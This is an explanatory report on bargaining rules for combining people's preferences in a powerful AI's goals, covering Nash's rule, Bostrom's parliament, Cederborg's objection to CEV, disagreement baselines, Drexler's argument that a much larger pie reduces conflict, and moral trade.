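Tripling Ben's utilities doesn't change the outcome under Nash's rule or the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, so neither needs an interpersonal comparison. The plain sum and equal gains both need one. Tripling gives Ben more under the sum, because each of his gains now counts for more, but less under equal gains, because a small improvement for him now counts as much as a big one for Ana. A utility monster, who gets far more utility than others from the same resources, would therefore do very well under the sum and badly under equal gains.

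### How a bargain produces weights

At Nash's deal, a small gain for Ana reduces Ben's utility by 2.31 times as much. (The frontier's slope is −4*x*, and 4 × 0.577 = 2.31.) If an AI puts a weight of 2.31 on Ana and 1 on Ben, it can't raise the weighted sum by moving in either direction. Because the frontier curves, no other deal has as high a sum, so the AI would choose the same deal as Nash's rule. The Kalai–Smorodinsky deal corresponds to weights of 2.47 to 1, and equal gains to 3.12 to 1.

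Nash's rule gives the ratio of 2.31 without Ana and Ben having to agree on it in advance. Each person's weight is 1 divided by their gain, and 1/0.577 is 2.31 times 1/1.333. If we triple Ben's utilities, his gain triples, his weight falls to a third, and the AI acts as before. Armstrong, in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, calls this a collective normalisation, because the scale for Ana's utilities depends on Ben's preferences as well as her own. Nash's rule can also settle cases that weights can't, such as paperclips and staples, where it picks the fair lottery.

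The same rescaling shows why Nash's conditions lead to a product. Dividing Ana's utilities by 0.577 and Ben's by 1.333 turns Nash's deal into (1, 1). The frontier touches the line where the two utilities add up to 2 at that point, and lies below it everywhere else. If every deal on or below that line were available, Ana and Ben would be in identical positions, so they would have to gain equally, and the only such deal on the line is (1, 1). Removing the imaginary deals leaves (1, 1) available, so under the fourth condition it must remain the choice.

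This argument also suggests a defence of Nash's rule, because a utilitarian and an egalitarian would both choose its deal, (1, 1), on the new scale. The utilitarian would choose it because no deal has a higher total. An egalitarian who wants to help whoever has less would choose it because any other deal gives somebody less than 1. But we found the scale by working backwards from the deal, which weakens the defence. A utilitarian who believes that Ben really gains three times as much as Ana has no reason to adopt a scale that removes the difference.

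Nash's symmetry condition also treats Ana and Ben as equal parties from the start. When the parties stand for groups of different sizes, we need a weighted version of the rule. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, study one for a person who is unsure which moral theory is true. It maximises

*(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂*

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the probabilities the person assigns to the two theories. For people, they could be shares of the population. If Ben has a twin with identical preferences, Ana's exponent is 1/3, the twins' is 2/3, and the deal moves from (0.577, 1.333) to (0.447, 1.6). So bargaining can settle the scale of Ben's utility, but not how many votes he and his twin should have. A villain with a trillion copies of himself would do as well under this rule as under a plain sum.

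The result also depends on whether people settle their disputes together or one at a time. In a case adapted from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Ana and Ben disagree about two decisions. Ana cares a lot about the first and a little about the second, and Ben is the other way round. If one of them wins both, the winner gets 10 and the loser gets −10. If each wins the decision they care about more, both get 9, and if each wins the decision they care about less, both get −9. If we apply Nash's rule to each decision separately, measuring gains from each person's worse option, it selects a fair coin toss each time, so both can expect 0. When they bargain over the two decisions together, the rule selects the outcome worth 9 to each.

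An AI that used Nash's rule would therefore do best to apply it once, choosing among complete plans for everything it might do, and keep the resulting weights. Otherwise its weights would change from one decision to the next, and no single utility function would describe its choices. But nobody can list every plan, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider it a drawback that the rule's results depend on how we divide up decisions. They tentatively prefer adding up normalised utilities, at least for moral theories.

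### Which compromise do people prefer?

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested whether people's judgements fit the sum or the product. They recruited adults in the United States through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, with 102 people in each of four conditions. Participants imagined their local health department choosing between three proposals that would affect three groups, and had to pick the "best compromise". The proposals could shorten waits for appointments or travel times, lengthen lives, or cut the cost of a medical visit.

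In one case, each group had 33 people. One proposal would save them $1, $101 and $101 per visit, and another would save every group $51. The first has the higher sum, 203 against 153. The second has the higher product, 132,651 against 10,201. (The third proposal was worse on both counts.)

Some participants saw only the numbers. Others also saw a bar chart whose area showed the sum, a set of three-dimensional boxes whose volume showed the product, or both. The table covers cases where the two rules gave different results, with 216 answers in each condition. Random guessing would give 33%.

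| Visual aid | Chose the higher product | Chose the higher sum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 17% |
| Area chart | 76% | 12% |
| Volume chart | 67% | 18% |
| Both charts | 73% | 11% |

Participants favored the product over the sum in every condition, even when the chart displayed the sum. The 54% is the least reliable figure because many people probably misread the numbers when they were shown without a chart. In cases where both rules recommended the same proposal, only 42% of people without a chart chose it, compared with 64% to 76% of those with one.

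These scenarios used only the values 1, 51 and 101, with groups of equal size. Ties aside, the rules can then give different answers only when the choice is between 101 for two groups and 1 for the third, which has the higher sum, and 51 for everyone, which has the higher product. People who chose 51 for everyone may have been following something like Nash's rule, but they may just have liked equality or wanted to protect the worst-off group.

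Moore and colleagues addressed this with further comparisons. They repeated the test with values drawn from the whole range between 1 and 101 and found the same trend. They also compared the product with a sum that subtracts a penalty for inequality. Whenever the two measures gave different answers, participants preferred the option with the highest product, however large the penalty. Participants also preferred that option to the one selected by a rule that helps only the worst-off group. In an earlier experiment the researchers cite, people preferred the highest total to helping the worst off. These results suggest that people want something between maximising the total and helping only the worst off. Nash's rule is such a compromise, because maximising a product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms of people's gains, so doubling a small gain counts as much as doubling a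 large one.

GPT-4 also preferred the product, by a wider margin than people did. But in the scenarios with three values where both rules recommended the same proposal, it chose that proposal more often than chance only if the prompt explained how to calculate the product. Claude 3 performed similarly, and smaller models were closer to guessing. GPT-4's preference for the product therefore doesn't show that it could be trusted to find compromises, and all these models are several generations old.

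The sum and product rules gave different answers about 15% of the time in Value Kaleidoscope, a dataset of everyday moral dilemmas. They differed in only 0.7% of cases in the Moral Machine data, which concern whom a self-driving car should spare.

We can learn less from the experiment about bargaining between people who can refuse, because participants judged as outsiders, every proposal helped every group, and no group could walk away or threaten another. Nash's rule is much less appealing when the parties have unequal alternatives to a deal.

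### What each party gets without a deal

If the frontier is still *y = 2(1 − x²)* but Ben can now secure 1 on his own, Nash's rule maximises *x(y − 1)*, and its deal moves from (0.577, 1.333) to (0.408, 1.667). The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule now gives (0.437, 1.618), and equal gains gives (0.5, 1.5). Only the plain sum gives the same deal as before, because it doesn't depend on the disagreement point.

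If Ben is free to refuse, the original equal-gains deal has to change, because it gave him 0.781, which he would now turn down. But Nash's original deal gave him 1.333, which he would still accept. Nash's rule gives him more anyway, reducing Ana's gain by nearly a third. The main objection to using bargaining rules as a standard of fairness is that they reward people for having better outside options, even when a smaller share would have been enough to win their agreement.

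Threats have the same effect. Suppose that without a deal Ben could push Ana down to −1 and still get 0 himself. Under Nash's rule, avoiding that loss then counts as part of Ana's gain from a deal.

| Without a deal | Ana, under Nash | Ben, under Nash |
|---|---|---|
| Both get 0 | 0.577 | 1.333 |
| Ana gets 0, Ben gets 1 | 0.408 | 1.667 |
| Ana gets −1, Ben gets 0 | 0.333 | 1.778 |
| A fair coin decides who gets their best outcome | 0.608 | 1.262 |

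We could ignore threats and measure gains from what would happen if neither party tried to influence the other, but somebody would then have to decide which actions count as threats. Ben could also claim to want to hurt Ana for its own sake, or train himself to want it. A rule that ignores threats but respects preferences would not guard against this.

### Bostrom's parliament and Cederborg's objection

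The coin toss in the last row of the table resembles a proposal that the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed with Toby Ord and described in *Moral uncertainty* (2009). It was also meant for someone unsure which moral theory is true. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain for one another's support and then vote, and the person follows the result. If someone assigns 90% probability to egoism and 10% to utilitarianism, the utilitarian delegates can give way on most issues in return for support on the few they care about most. The person might live selfishly but donate part of their income to research on preventing human extinction. Bostrom called the model a metaphor that was probably not exactly right.

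With ordinary majority voting, the delegates for egoism could ignore everyone else. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that the vote is a lottery, in which an option with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of winning, although the option with the most votes actually wins. *The parliamentary approach to moral uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) later developed a version of the idea based on such a lottery.

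On Arbital, Yudkowsky applied the parliament to CEV, with delegates who represent people instead of theories. A delegate who makes no deal can vote for what their person wants most and expect it to win with probability equal to one vote's share of the total. The disagreement point is therefore a random dictator, in which the AI picks one person at random and does whatever that person wants most.

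Thomas Cederborg, in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, pointed out that this gives enormous power to anyone who truly wants to hurt others. Yudkowsky accepted the objection in 2023 and restated it with numbers. Suppose an empty future is worth 0 to ordinary people, and the best future is worth 1. The other 1% of the population would like to create a hell for everyone but themselves, and this is worth −100 to everyone else. If any ordinary dictator would bring about the best future, the lottery is worth

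*0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01*

to each ordinary person. Even an offer of nothing is better than that. Their delegates would let the 1% use all the world's resources as they pleased, as long as they didn't create the hell.

The less the 1% care about anything except hurting others, the more resources the parliament has to give them. Suppose they value the hell at 1 and an ordinary dictator's future at 0, so the lottery is worth 0.01 to them. If having all the resources, without hurting anybody, is worth 0.5 to them, then 2% of the resources is as good as the lottery (assuming that value rises in proportion to resources). If having all the resources is worth only 0.02, they need half. If it is worth 0.01, they need everything, and the other 99% would still prefer that to the lottery.

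In Cederborg's example, a few religious fanatics sincerely believe that all heretics deserve the worst possible punishment. Without anyone bluffing or lying, the heretics' delegates agree to vote for a lesser punishment because they think even a few votes for the worst one might succeed. The lesser punishment can still be appalling if the AI can devise something far worse.

One reader replied that true fanatics are rare, and that there might be none left after CEV's extrapolation. But rarity helps only if the harm is limited. One person in a million affects the lottery as much as the 1% did if that person's favourite outcome is a million times as bad as the best is good. The reader also suggested that future minds might be able to feel happiness as intense as their worst suffering. That would weaken the objection, which depends on hell being much worse than heaven is good.

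Cederborg's remedy is for the AI to ignore any preference about a particular person, call him Steve, unless the preference expresses concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of counting it. This resembles Harsanyi's exclusion of malice, but Steve has a say in which preferences count. The fanatics could no longer threaten him with punishment. The remedy still needs a definition of when a preference is about Steve. Someone who wants to cut down a forest Steve loves may never have heard of him, and Cederborg warns that a clever AI could hurt people by attacking whatever they care about.

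### Choosing another baseline

If we reject the random dictator as the baseline for measuring gains, we need another. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list several options for bargaining between moral theories, including each party's worst outcome on the Pareto frontier. That baseline makes Cederborg's problem worse. The hell is on the frontier because the 1% like it best, so everyone else's gains start from −100. Giving all the resources to the 1% then lowers an ordinary person's gain only from 101 to 100. If we weight the groups by size, Nash's rule gives the 1% all the resources.

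The present world is a more natural choice, because it guarantees that nobody ends up worse off than today. But it builds today's inequalities into the bargaining. A billionaire starts with a fortune, while someone close to starvation has little to lose and would accept a small improvement. It also gives everyone a veto. Suppose one person sincerely believes that an AI which leaves heretics unpunished is worse than no AI. If a single heretic objects to being punished, there is no deal that both prefer to the present, so Nash's rule can't select one. Failed talks also wouldn't necessarily leave people in the present world, since they could lead to a race to build rival AIs, or to a war.

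Equal shares would remove the advantage of being rich. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, considers a similar idea for moral theories, which receive a person's resources in proportion to their probability and then bargain. For people, the baseline would be an equal share of the world's resources, from which everyone could trade. Equal shares alone don't meet Cederborg's objection. If the 1% can use their share to do 100 times as much harm as others can do good with the same amount, the baseline is again worth −0.01 to everyone else. A share would have to come without any right to use it against other people, and somebody would have to decide which uses those are. Some things also can't be divided. Ana and Ben can each own half the land in a valley, but they can't each decide whether to dam its river.

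The last candidate for the baseline is what each party could take by force. A commenter on Cederborg's post argued that powerful governments will compare any proposal with what they could get by acting alone, whatever baseline its designers prefer. That is a good reason to expect this baseline to affect which agreements get signed. But it is a terrible standard of fairness, because infants and uncontacted tribes could take nothing, and everyone else would have a reason to arm before the talks began. Fighting also destroys much of what the winner hopes to take, so what even a strong country could seize may be worth far less to it than a modest share of what a very powerful AI could produce.

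## Does a much larger pie make the shares matter less?

In the bargaining examples, the frontier Ana and Ben argued over moved only if somebody made a discovery. A very powerful AI could push it much further out. The engineer Eric Drexler argues that the frontier might move so far that fighting over shares would be foolish even for people who care only about themselves.

### Drexler's thousandfold pie

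In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a talk to effective altruists, Drexler (2018) starts with two parties who divide a fixed stock of resources, so whatever one gains, the other loses. Growth of 50% helps only a little. If each party holds half of a pie of size 1, and the pie grows to 1.5, both can gain. But if one party takes 90%, the other gets 0.15, much less than the 0.5 that party had before.

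The loser's preference reverses once the pie grows more than fivefold. If it grows a thousandfold and one party takes 90%, the other gets 100, which is 200 times its original holding and far better than letting the winner keep all the growth. Drexler uses "Paretotopia" for the region of outcomes in which every party sees very large gains. Some of these outcomes are very unequal. In one of his examples, the billionaires build starships, while the global poor have only orbital spacecraft.

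He measures gains with logarithmic utility, so each doubling of a party's resources adds the same amount. If the pie grows from 1 to 1,000, a party that keeps a half share goes from 0.5 to 500, which adds ln(1000), or 6.9. Raising its share to 90% would then take it from 500 to 900, which adds ln(1.8), or 0.59, less than a tenth as much. If the pie grows by only half, the larger share still adds 0.59, but the peaceful gain before it is only 0.41.

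Drexler also writes that "greed brings risk", because a party that tries to take nearly everything provokes resistance and may lose what it would have gained peacefully. A 2024 essay, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, adds that a conflict could end in global destruction. Drexler concludes that, given the risk, a party that tries to take nearly everything should expect to lose by it, so a selfish party should aim for a division that the others find reasonably fair. He also expects some wants to be fully satisfied, and more of what people value to be information, which one person can use without leaving less for the next. He concedes that the argument applies less well to rank and the wish for power over others.

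### How good would the odds have to be?

Drexler gives no odds, but a simple calculation, which is not his, shows how strong the effect could be. Each party can accept half of the larger pie or try to seize 90% of it. If the attempt fails, the growth is lost and the party keeps only the 0.5 it has today. With logarithmic utility, a pie that grows *k* times and a probability *p* of success, the attempt is worth making when

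*p × ln(0.9k) + (1 − p) × ln(0.5) > ln(0.5k)*

This simplifies to *p* > ln(*k*)/ln(1.8*k*). With linear utility, where each extra unit adds as much as the last, the condition is *p* > (0.5*k* − 0.5)/(0.9*k* − 0.5).

| Growth of the pie | Chance of success needed, logarithmic | Chance of success needed, linear | Smallest share worth accepting at even odds, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 41% | 29% | 55% |
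| 10 times | 80% | 53% | 21% |
| 100 times | 89% | 55% | 6.7% |
| 1,000 times | 92% | 56% | 2.1% |

With logarithmic utility, a party that would gamble at slightly worse than even odds when the pie grows by half needs a 92% chance of winning when it grows a thousandfold. With linear utility, the required chance never exceeds five ninths, or about 56%, because today's holding becomes negligible beside the larger pie and the party is left comparing a certain 50% share with a chance at a 90% share.

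The argument is strongest in the last column, which shows the smallest share a party would accept instead of attempting a grab with a 50% chance of success. When the pie grows by half, each party would insist on at least 55%, so no division satisfies both. When it grows a thousandfold, each would accept any share above 2.1%, so nearly every division satisfies both. People who disagreed widely about the weights could then still prefer one another's proposals to a fight. Under linear utility, each would insist on at least 45%, so far fewer divisions satisfy both.

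Growth also reduces the temptation to strike first out of fear. Suppose that if one party tries to share, there is an even chance that the other will seize 90% of the pie. If the pie grows by half, the first party does better to attempt a grab than to share, even if the grab is certain to fail, because a failed grab leaves it with what it has today. If the pie grows a thousandfold, a grab needs at least an 81% chance of success to be the better choice, because a party that shares ends up with 200 times what it has today even if the other seizes 90%.

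The victim has to be able to keep that 10%, though. If the winner can take the rest later, losing the first fight may mean losing everything. Drexler thinks it is possible to build defences that protect one party without threatening another, so that unequal wealth need not make anyone insecure. He says this needs further investigation.

The odds in the table are also each party's own estimate, so two overconfident rivals may both fight, like the duellists in the example of spurious unanimity.

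### What if the loser still shares in the growth?

So far, a failed grab has cost the grabber all the growth. But two parties might struggle for control of an AI that goes on producing whoever wins. Suppose the loser then receives 10% of the larger pie. The attempt is worth making when

*p × ln(0.9k) + (1 − p) × ln(0.1k) > ln(0.5k)*

Every term now contains ln(*k*), which cancels, so the condition is *p* > ln(5)/ln(9), or about 73%, whether the pie grows by half or a thousandfold. Under logarithmic utility, only the ratios between the shares matter. Growth multiplies the winning, losing and peaceful shares by the same factor, so it can make both parties vastly richer without making them any less inclined to fight.

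With logarithmic utility, the chance of success needed depends on what failure leaves behind:

| A failed grab leaves | Pie grows 1.5 times | Pie grows 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| Today's holding | 41% | 92% |
| 10% of the larger pie | 73% | 73% |
| 0.1% of the larger pie | 91% | 91% |
| 1% of today's holding | 90% | 95% |

Growth makes a large difference only in the first row. In the last row, a ruinous war, the parties have a strong reason to keep the peace even if the pie hardly grows. Nuclear deterrence, for example, doesn't depend on expecting a thousandfold increase in wealth. Drexler's argument therefore adds most to the case for peace where a fight would put future growth at risk but spare most of what people already have.

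A ceiling on utility is not enough to rescue the argument in the second row. Take the utility function −1/*x*, where *x* is a party's resources. It flattens out much faster than the logarithm and never rises above 0. With this function, a party that is sure of 10% if it loses needs a 90% chance of success instead of 73%, but the required chance is again the same at every *k*.

But the stakes do shrink. On this scale, the step from a half share to 90% is worth 0.59 when the pie grows by half and 0.0009 when it grows a thousandfold. Suppose fighting also lowers utility by a fixed 0.01, perhaps because of the danger of being killed. This raises the required chance of winning from 90% to only 90.2% in the smaller case, but in the larger case even certain victory would not justify fighting. With logarithmic utility, the same loss raises the required chance by half a percentage point at every *k*,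 because the stakes do not shrink as the pie grows. The dispute would also end if the parties could be completely satisfied. If a party has everything it wants once it has 100 units, 10% of the thousandfold pie is enough, and it has no reason to risk anything for more.

So growth reduces conflict over shares if fighting endangers the growth, or if people's wants level off fast enough that the ordinary losses from fighting outweigh the gain from a larger share. Logarithmic utility alone doesn't give this result.

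### One large step or many small ones

Drexler himself has doubts about the logarithm. A footnote in the 2024 essay describes someone who has $100,000 a year to spend. Under logarithmic utility, she should care as much about going from $100 million to $200 million as about going from $100,000 to $200,000. He thinks most people would care far more about doubling what they have now than about doubling a windfall that had already changed their lives. If so, the thresholds based on the logarithm are too low. For example, if utility is −1/*x* and the pie grows a thousandfold, a party that would be left with today's holding if it failed needs a 99.96% chance of success, instead of 92%.

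He infers from this example that the value of an outcome depends on the situation from which a person views it. But then, once the same woman has her $100 million, doubling it may matter to her as much as doubling $100,000 matters now. An agreement signed before the growth would have to hold afterwards, when a larger share looked worth fighting for again. A fixed utility function like −1/*x* would explain her present preference without this problem. How long a peaceful division would last therefore depends partly on which explanation is right, and we can't determine that from thought experiments about windfalls.

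The argument also works only if people treat the whole expansion as a single decision. A thousandfold gain amounts to about seventeen successive gains of 50%. Parties that looked only at the next gain would need a 41% chance of success to justify fighting, and might fight at any step. At 3.5% a year, which Drexler gives as the typical rate of world growth, each step takes about twelve years and the whole expansion about two centuries. Someone who looked further ahead would see that she could also lose all the later gains if a grab failed, but only if she expected those gains to come.

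AI might speed up the process. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, cite the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that the world economy could double every year, or even every month, once machines match human intelligence. A thousandfold gain takes about ten doublings, so it would arrive in ten months to ten years, and ten years is still long enough for many separate disputes.

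For this reason, Drexler spends much of his talk on how people could come to see the prospect in advance. In 2018 he thought there was no overlap between the technologies that engineers could show to be realistic and those that officials found credible. He proposed starting with possibilities that officials could discuss without embarrassment, such as very cheap solar power and large-scale automation. Unofficial talks between countries, known as track-two diplomacy, could then produce draft agreements. If events later discredited business as usual, governments would have a better alternative, and each would know that the others knew about it.

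### What studies of income and happiness show

Research on income supports the general idea that extra money matters less to people who have more. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness, but Are Richer People Less Happy* (2022) reviews the evidence and reports the standard finding that higher income goes with greater happiness, most strongly among the poorest. The details depend on what researchers measure. In a Gallup sample of Americans, daily emotional well-being stopped rising at an income of about $75,000, while people's overall judgement of their lives kept improving. Another American study, which recorded people's experiences during the day, found no such plateau. Analyses of time-use surveys found no relationship between income and daily happiness.

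Matthew Killingsworth and Daniel Kahneman, who had been on opposite sides of the plateau dispute, later worked with Barbara Mellers to reconcile their results. They concluded that average happiness rises in a straight line with the logarithm of income, but that among the unhappiest 20% it flattens once household income passes $100,000. In *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, Arslan (2024) objects to this threshold, which the team took from Kahneman's earlier work instead of estimating it from the new data. The team then fitted separate lines below and above the threshold, which allows happiness to jump there. Among the unhappiest 15% it does jump upwards, which makes little sense if money is supposed to stop helping at that point.

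The average relationship resembles Drexler's logarithmic curve, but we can't extrapolate it to a thousandfold gain. Such a gain would take a household from $50,000 a year to $50 million, far beyond the incomes of nearly everyone who answers these surveys. Rating scales also have a maximum, so ratings can't keep rising with the logarithm of income indefinitely. For the reason Sen gave against Harsanyi, happiness ratings also may not match the utilities for gambles that the calculations about fighting need.

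Comparing richer and poorer people at one time also mixes two effects, because the richer people have higher incomes and are richer than their neighbours. Yu and Chen (2016), in *Income and Well-Being*, tried to separate these effects using data on 30,144 people in 162 Chinese counties. Higher income and higher income relative to other people's were both linked to less negative emotion, but only relative income was linked to more positive emotion. If this holds elsewhere, raising everyone's income a thousandfold might relieve much misery but add less joy than a comparison of today's rich and poor would suggest. That would be an enormous benefit, but it wouldn't show that people would stop caring about their shares.

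### Small shares of an enormous economy

Bostrom and colleagues draw a more modest conclusion from abundance, and it survives most of these objections. If a state were so rich that 0.1% of its output could give everyone in the world an excellent life, it might not matter much whether the state gave 0.1%, 1% or 10%, but the difference between 0.1% and nothing would be immense. They calculate that the world economy would have to reach 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, about six doublings, for 5% of it to give every person a basic income of $40,000 a year. At a thousand times its 2017 size, by the same arithmetic, that income would cost less than 0.5% of output.

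They call the willingness to give such a small amount "epsilon-magnanimity", after the letter mathematicians use for a tiny quantity. It can protect weak preferences as well as poor people. Suppose a planner cares mostly about people who want cheap meat and only slightly about animals. While the economy is small, she allows factory farming. If it grows enough, she reaches a point where ending the practice costs so little that her slight concern is enough to make her do it. A planner who cared nothing for animals would never reach that point. So in a very rich world, whether the powerful are generous at all matters more than how generous they are.

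This applies to values that a limited amount of resources can satisfy and that nobody opposes except because of the cost. A larger pie would not help Ben build his city where Ana wants her forest. A guaranteed minimum also makes a fight more likely, because it protects people who try to seize more and fail. With logarithmic utility and a thousandfold pie, guaranteeing everyone 10% of the pie lowers the chance of success that makes a grab worthwhile from 92% to 73%. A guarantee of 0.1% lowers it only to 91% and still leaves the loser with twice what they have today. A very small guarantee would therefore protect the weak without making aggression much safer.

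Uncertainty about who will benefit from AI gives people another reason to agree on shares early. For most people, extra wealth adds less utility the richer they are, so they would gain from a kind of insurance in which whoever does well compensates the rest. Bostrom and colleagues think the same is true of power, and suggest that most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than take a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. This reason for agreeing early weakens as people learn who is ahead.

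They also give an argument for sharing that doesn't depend on diminishing utility. If building a superintelligence endangers everyone, then a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI bears part of the risk, so fairness requires that she receive part of the benefit if all goes well. A larger pie doesn't weaken her claim, but it does make the claim much easier to meet.

### Is there a pot of gold?

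Writers associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, have gone further than Drexler. They argue that the universe contains far more than enough resources for everyone, so people would gain about equally whoever built the first safe superintelligence, and would lose about equally if nobody built one. They therefore consider it a mistake to see the race for superintelligence as a fight over scarce resources.

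This claim depends on the builders having already committed themselves to a plan, such as CEV, that keeps their own values from shaping the future more than other people's do. Abundance means they give up little by being fair, but only the commitment ensures that they will be. Someone who doubts the commitment therefore has good reason to care who wins.

Nate Soares of MIRI argues that the commitment would come fairly naturally to the right people. In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, Soares (2022) writes that it should not matter who does the job if they do it correctly, because they would hand the decision to a process that leaves room for moral growth. He guesses that a superintelligence extrapolating only his wishes would act almost exactly like one extrapolating everybody's, since he would want it to consult everybody. In a discussion of *The goal should be to cause the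 future to be great*, a critic called the claim that it shouldn't matter who does the job "literally false". A defender answered that nobody expects people to agree about vanilla and chocolate.

People often defend such guesses by saying that one person's selfish wishes would be satisfied almost at once, leaving nearly all the universe's resources for the welfare of others. That is plausible for food, houses and even starships. But the person in control would still have to decide how to use the remaining resources, and would do so according to their own idea of what is good for others. Someone else in control might be just as unselfish and want to use them quite differently.

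## Which conflicts would remain however large the pie?

Growth settles a dispute only when people can get enough of what they want. The commenter under Arbital's article on CEV expected growth to satisfy anyone who wants a happy, normal life, but to do much less for wishes about the world as a whole. Fulfilling any of these wishes takes resources, so they almost always conflict. The commenter wrote that they are also the wishes that really matter to an altruist who adds up everybody's good.

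### Wishes that use up everything

Suppose Ana wants as many flourishing human lives as possible, and Ben wants as many blissful artificial minds as possible. Both have linear utility, so the billionth life or mind adds as much as the first. Neither will ever have enough, but the resources they can use are finite because the expansion of the universe has put most galaxies beyond the reach of any ship. Ben can't use any galaxy that Ana fills. If ten times as many galaxies came within reach, both could be ten times better off. But this would only rescale the utility of every share by ten, so they would have as much reason as before to argue over shares.

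Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that great wealth would make such wishes more important. Most people want some things they can soon have enough of, such as comfort, and other things they can't. While resources are scarce, they spend mostly on comfort. As they get richer, extra comfort benefits them less, until they gain more by spending on the other things.

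A simple calculation, made for this report, shows how sharply a person's spending can shift from herself to a cause as her resources grow. Suppose Ana's utility is ln(*c*) + *x*/1,000, where *c* is the number of units of resources she spends on herself and *x* is the number she spends on her cause. An extra unit spent on herself adds about 1/*c*, which is more than the 1/1,000 it would add if spent on the cause, until *c* reaches 1,000. She therefore spends her first 1,000 units on herself and everything after that on the cause. If she holds 0.5 units today, she spends all of it on herself, but if she had half a million units, 99.8% would go to the cause.

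This can undo the effect of growth that Drexler relied on. Suppose again that Ana can accept half of the larger pie or try to seize 90% of it, keeping what she has today if she fails. With a pie a thousand times today's size, she would spend either share entirely on herself, so she needs a 92% chance of success for the attempt to be worthwhile, the same as someone with logarithmic utility. Growth has made her more peaceful up to this point, but further growth makes her less so: she needs only a 74% chance at ten thousand times today's size and 56% at a million times, the same as someone whose utility is linear throughout.

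These wishes need not be altruistic. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to collect galaxies just to own them. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a real return of 5%. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. Moorhouse and MacAskill take this as weak evidence that even vast wealth won't lead people to give away a much larger share.

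Altruists can disagree too, even if they all believe that pleasure is the only good. They may differ over which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. These differences hardly matter today, because they would all start by curing diseases and ending poverty, but they would matter a great deal in deciding what to do with a galaxy.

### Wishes that can't both come true

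Ana and Ben can at least split the galaxies equally, which gives each of them half the value of having them all. Some conflicts can't be settled this way. Suppose Ana wants people to settle every galaxy and Ben wants a universe that nobody has touched. If Ben values each untouched galaxy separately, they can still split them. But if a single settlement ruins what he cares about, leaving half the galaxies untouched is worth nothing to him. They could toss a coin, but no division would give both part of what they want.

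Positional goods cause the same problem. If Ana and Ben each want to own more galaxy-sized works of art than the other, at least one of them will be disappointed however many galaxies there are.

Some disagreements about AI may remain however large the pie. The *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts a "humanity forever" view, on which a future without recognisably human values would seem empty, with the view that a great future must be radically different from humanity today. People on both sides want to avoid an obvious catastrophe, but they may disagree deeply about what should come next. They could share the universe if the first group only wants human civilisation to continue somewhere, but not if it wants human values to guide the future everywhere.

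### Two regions

When people can divide resources, they may do much better than splitting them equally. Suppose an AI has to divide two equal-sized regions between Ana and Ben. Ana puts 0.9 of her value on the near region and 0.1 on the far one, and Ben does the reverse. Both have linear utility, so half a region is worth half as much as the whole.

| Division | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Half of each region to each person | 0.5 | 0.5 |
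| Near region to Ana, far region to Ben | **0.9** | **0.9** |
| Far region to Ana, near region to Ben | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If they start with half of each region and swap, each one's utility rises from 0.5 to 0.9. They gain because they value different things, and the same swap would still help if the regions were a thousand times larger.

Now suppose their values are identical and selfish, so that each puts 0.9 on owning the near region and 0.1 on owning the far one. Their utilities then sum to 1 under every division, and no swap can help one without hurting the other. (If their values were identical and unselfish, there would be no conflict, because neither would care who owned what.) The selfish rivals still have a reason not to fight, because fighting would destroy some of what they both want. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) argues more generally that rivals with different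 values may both expect more from a compromise than from a winner-take-all contest.

People can also gain by using the same resources for two purposes. Suppose Ana cares only about bliss and Ben only about wisdom, and a society can be both blissful and wise. If each values such a society 80% as much as the one they would design alone, devoting all the resources to it gives each 80% of what they would get from controlling everything. An equal split would give each 50%, so sharing is better whenever the figure is above 50%. Moorhouse and MacAskill call these shared uses hybrid goods, but they doubt that many exist for people with linear values, whose ideal uses of resources are likely to be very specific.

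Similar views can make compromise harder. Two people who both put worship first, but worship different gods, have no hybrid goal to agree on. Either might find it easier to strike a deal with someone who cares mainly about the environment.

### Moral trade

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) describes trades that are possible because people have different moral views. In one example, Victoria is a vegetarian because farmed animals suffer. Her friend Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty and doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that she will give 1% of her income to fight poverty as long as he stops eating meat. She roughly doubles what she does for animals, and he gets several hundred dollars a year for the poor by giving up a convenience.

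Such trades are possible even between opponents. Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Since the two donations would largely cancel out, they agree to give both to Oxfam, which they both support. The deal can work even if each believes their own side uses money twice as well as the other side does. Each then thinks the two political donations together would do as much good as $500 given to their own side. Each should prefer giving the $2,000 to Oxfam if they think a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar given to their own side.

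People have already tried this. In the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites helped voters in different states swap votes, so that a Ralph Nader supporter in a closely fought state could vote for Al Gore while a Gore supporter in a safe state voted for Nader. A federal appeals court later ruled that honest vote swapping without payment was legal. In 2012 a site called Repledge planned to cancel out equal donations to the Republicans and the Democrats and send the money to charity instead, but it closed before making any trades, presumably because of unresolved questions about election law.

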